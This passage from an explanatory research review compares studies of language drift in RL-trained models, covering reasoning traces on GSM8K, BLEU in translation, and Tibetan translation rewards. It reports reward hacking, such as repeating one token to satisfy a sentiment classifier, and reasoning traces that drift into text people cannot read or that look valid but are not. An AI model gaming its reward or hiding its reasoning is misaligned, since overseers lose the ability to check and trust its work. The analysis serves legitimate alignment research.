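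Elastic Reset's advantage over PPO on the reviews is uncertain. Its final scores are better by 0.015 in sentiment and 0.13 in perplexity, but both differences are smaller than the standard errors over five runs. The team's trade-off curves show a clearer advantage. For the technical answers, the reported spread in reward comes from using three reward models, not from repeated training runs. The coding test, HumanEval, has 164 problems, so the difference between 11.0% and 7.8% is about five problems.

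One detail of the method didn't carry over. In the translation game, resetting to the original model kept less of the English than resetting to the average, but with film reviews it worked better when sentiment scores were high.

Like the game, both tasks start from a model that already writes English, train it with a policy gradient, and use a reward that doesn't directly measure how good the English is. But in these tasks the scorer reads the model's own text and never changes. If GPT-2 swapped "wonderful" and "terrible", its sentiment score would drop, and the classifier would not adapt to the swap. The model can therefore drift from English only in ways the scorer doesn't penalise.

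Noukhovitch and colleagues treat language drift, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the reward) and the loss of other abilities as closely related problems. Sullivan and Koller separate them, setting aside cases such as a model that repeats one token to score well with a sentiment classifier, and studying new usage that is internally coherent. The distinction is useful here because a reader can understand "punk" as "child" only after learning that usage. The 2023 results are therefore better evidence about the harm from optimising a fixed reward than about private codes.

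They also provide little evidence about Lee and colleagues' remedies. A KL penalty, which is related to the language-model reward, had become standard by 2023, but Noukhovitch and colleagues note that nobody had used grounding in pictures for training on human feedback or at scale.

### Which newer experiments resemble the game?

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 are close enough to compare. Sullivan and Koller trained models to reason about maths problems. In *TAT-R1*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write out its reasoning before translating. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on Tibetan translation and headlines in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*.

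| Experiment | Free intermediate text | What the reward scores | Does the reader of the text adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| translation game, task-only | the English message | the final German | yes, the receiver |
| Sullivan and Koller | the reasoning | the final answer | yes, the same model |
| Li and colleagues | the reasoning | the translation and, in the full version, the reasoning | yes, the same model |
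| Zhang and colleagues | none | the translation or headline itself | no, a fixed scorer |

The experiment by Sullivan and Koller is the closest match to the translation game. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a trace, and then continues from it to an answer, so the same network is both sender and receiver. If the reward depends only on the answer, the trace can change as freely as the English message in the game.

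### Reasoning traces

Sullivan and Koller used three small models: Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, with about one billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 1.5 billion. In separate runs, they trained each model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and by supervised training on worked solutions. They did five runs for each model and method, 30 in total.

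To test readability, the researchers cut each trace off at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length. Three other language models had to guess the final answer from the partial trace without seeing the problem. A guess counted if it matched the trained model's answer, even if that answer was wrong.

For each model, the researchers subtracted the supervised score from the reinforcement-learning score at every cut and summarised the differences as an area under the curve. The area was −0.24 for Llama, −0.17 for Gemma and +0.02 for Qwen. Rewarding only the answer gave less readable traces than supervised training in Llama and Gemma, and about equally readable ones in Qwen. The pattern was the same when the researchers compared checkpoints with similar accuracy.

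In one example, a Llama model trained on the reward confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. This resembles semantic drift, but it could also be a reasoning mistake, and unlike in the translation game, there is no French caption to check the intended meaning against.

There are several reasons to be careful with the readability result:

- The study compares two trained models with each other, while the game compares a sender before and after training. Part of the difference could come from supervised training making traces more predictable.
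- A trace that restates the problem in perfect English before calculating would score badly, because its early parts don't reveal the answer.
- The readers were themselves small models, with between 0.5 and about one billion parameters, so the scores don't directly measure what people could follow.

Sullivan and Koller also acknowledge that they used only one dataset and that their models' traces never became as illegible as some from frontier models.

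Sullivan and Koller explain the exception by how much each model had to learn. Before training, all three models kept writing further problems after answering. If either its first or its last answer counts, Qwen was already right about 61% of the time, compared with 79% after training on the reward, so much of its improvement came from learning to stop. The other two models had to find new behaviour, and Sullivan and Koller propose that new language arises as a side effect of that search. This fits the translation game, where invented words like "acacgame" seemed to appear when the sender had not learned the right word. But with only three models, the proposal depends heavily on Qwen, which may differ from the others for other reasons.

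A second test gave the traces to other runs of the same model. For Llama and Gemma, runs trained on the reward followed each other's traces less well than supervised runs did, with gaps of −0.17 and −0.09 respectively. One would expect this if each run develops its own usage, as one of the 2019 runs did with "punk".

### Does readable reasoning cost performance?

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any limit on language drift limits the reward a model can reach. But they define drift broadly, as the KL divergence from human language to the model over the trace and the answer together. A model that puts all its probability on the right answer gives none to the wrong answers that people sometimes write, so its drift is infinite even if its reasoning is in perfect English. The proof therefore doesn't show that keeping the English readable must reduce performance.

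They acknowledge that the divergence can come entirely from the answers, but argue that this still counts as drift. If a model gives human-like reasoning and then the right answer to a problem that people usually get wrong, they argue, the reasoning must have changed its meaning. That argument is weaker for school maths, where people can write correct reasoning in ordinary language. The translation game also has examples of protecting the language without hurting task performance, since Lee and colleagues' language-model reward improved both the English and the German.

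Evidence from larger models points the other way, though Sullivan and Koller report it second-hand. The developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero found that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. A penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but lowered performance. Sullivan and Koller doubt that mixing counts as drift, because bilingual people do it too. They also cite Jose (2025), which found illegible passages in the reasoning of frontier models and considerably worse performance when the passages were removed. So the models were using text that people couldn't read, much as the receiver used the 2019 messages. But a study of finished models can't show which part of their training produced the illegible text.

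Readable traces may also be wrong. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) points out that rewarding correct answers favours traces that help produce them, whether or not those traces are valid derivations. The translation game has no real counterpart to this problem, because a message only needs to be fluent and translate the French correctly.

Comparable measurements seem to be missing for messages between jointly trained language models. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) argues that joint training rewards agents for sending only the distinctions their partners need. It cites the 2019 translation game as its precedent for drift in agents that begin with natural language, so it adds no new measurement of that drift.

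### What newer translation work says about BLEU

Li and colleagues trained the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason and then translate. Their basic reward was COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. When they added BLEU to the reward, BLEU rose by 2.8 to 4.9 points on three test sets. But two other learned measures fell on all three, COMETKiwi by 1.7 to 4.5 points and XCOMET by 1.0 to 2.3.

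The learned measures belong to the same family as the basic reward, so adding any other reward might have lowered them. But that can't be the whole explanation, because on the English–German test, adding a reward for translating the important nouns correctly raised BLEU and both learned measures. Rewarding exact wording through BLEU probably did some harm, although the study has no human judgements to confirm it.

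In the English–Chinese results, with COMET as the only quality reward, BLEU fell from 37.4 to 36.1 while COMETKiwi rose from 71.7 to 75.8. A fall of one or two points in English BLEU in the game could likewise come from different but equally good wording rather than drift. Such wording is much less likely to explain the fall of nearly 15 points in 2019, especially given messages such as "table table table".

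TAT-R1 is structured like the game, but its tests score only the translation, so they can't show whether the reasoning became less readable. The full version adds a reward for reasoning that mentions the important source nouns and their reference translations. This raised terminology accuracy on the English–German test from 55.7% to 56.4%. Guiding the reasoning therefore did no visible harm on that test, though a bare list of word pairs could have earned the same reward.

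Zhang and colleagues compared BLEU-type scores with the preferences of a language model, GPT-5.2. They trained one version of Qwen3-4B on human reference texts (the supervised model) and another with a reward for matching the meaning of those texts. In translation, the supervised model scored 60.1 BLEU and the reward-trained model 45.2, and GPT-5.2 also preferred the supervised model, by 59.2% to 33.5%. In headline writing, the supervised model again had more overlap with the references, but GPT-5.2 preferred the reward-trained model, by 51.2% to 35.1%.

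This contrast supports using BLEU to detect at least large differences in the game, where the source sentence fixes the meaning. It also suggests that BLEU would be a poor guide to drift in open-ended writing, where many different texts can be good.

One of the study's results illustrates the relabelling argument, although the study has no free intermediate text and no reader that adapts. The fixed scorer could compare meanings across languages, so Tibetan and Chinese wording could earn similar rewards. Without a separate check on the script, the model often mixed the two languages. In a version whose reward combined BLEU and meaning, removing the check lowered the similarity to the reference from 0.62 to 0.23. The reward didn't determine which language the model should use, and a simple rule about which characters it could use was enough to settle this.
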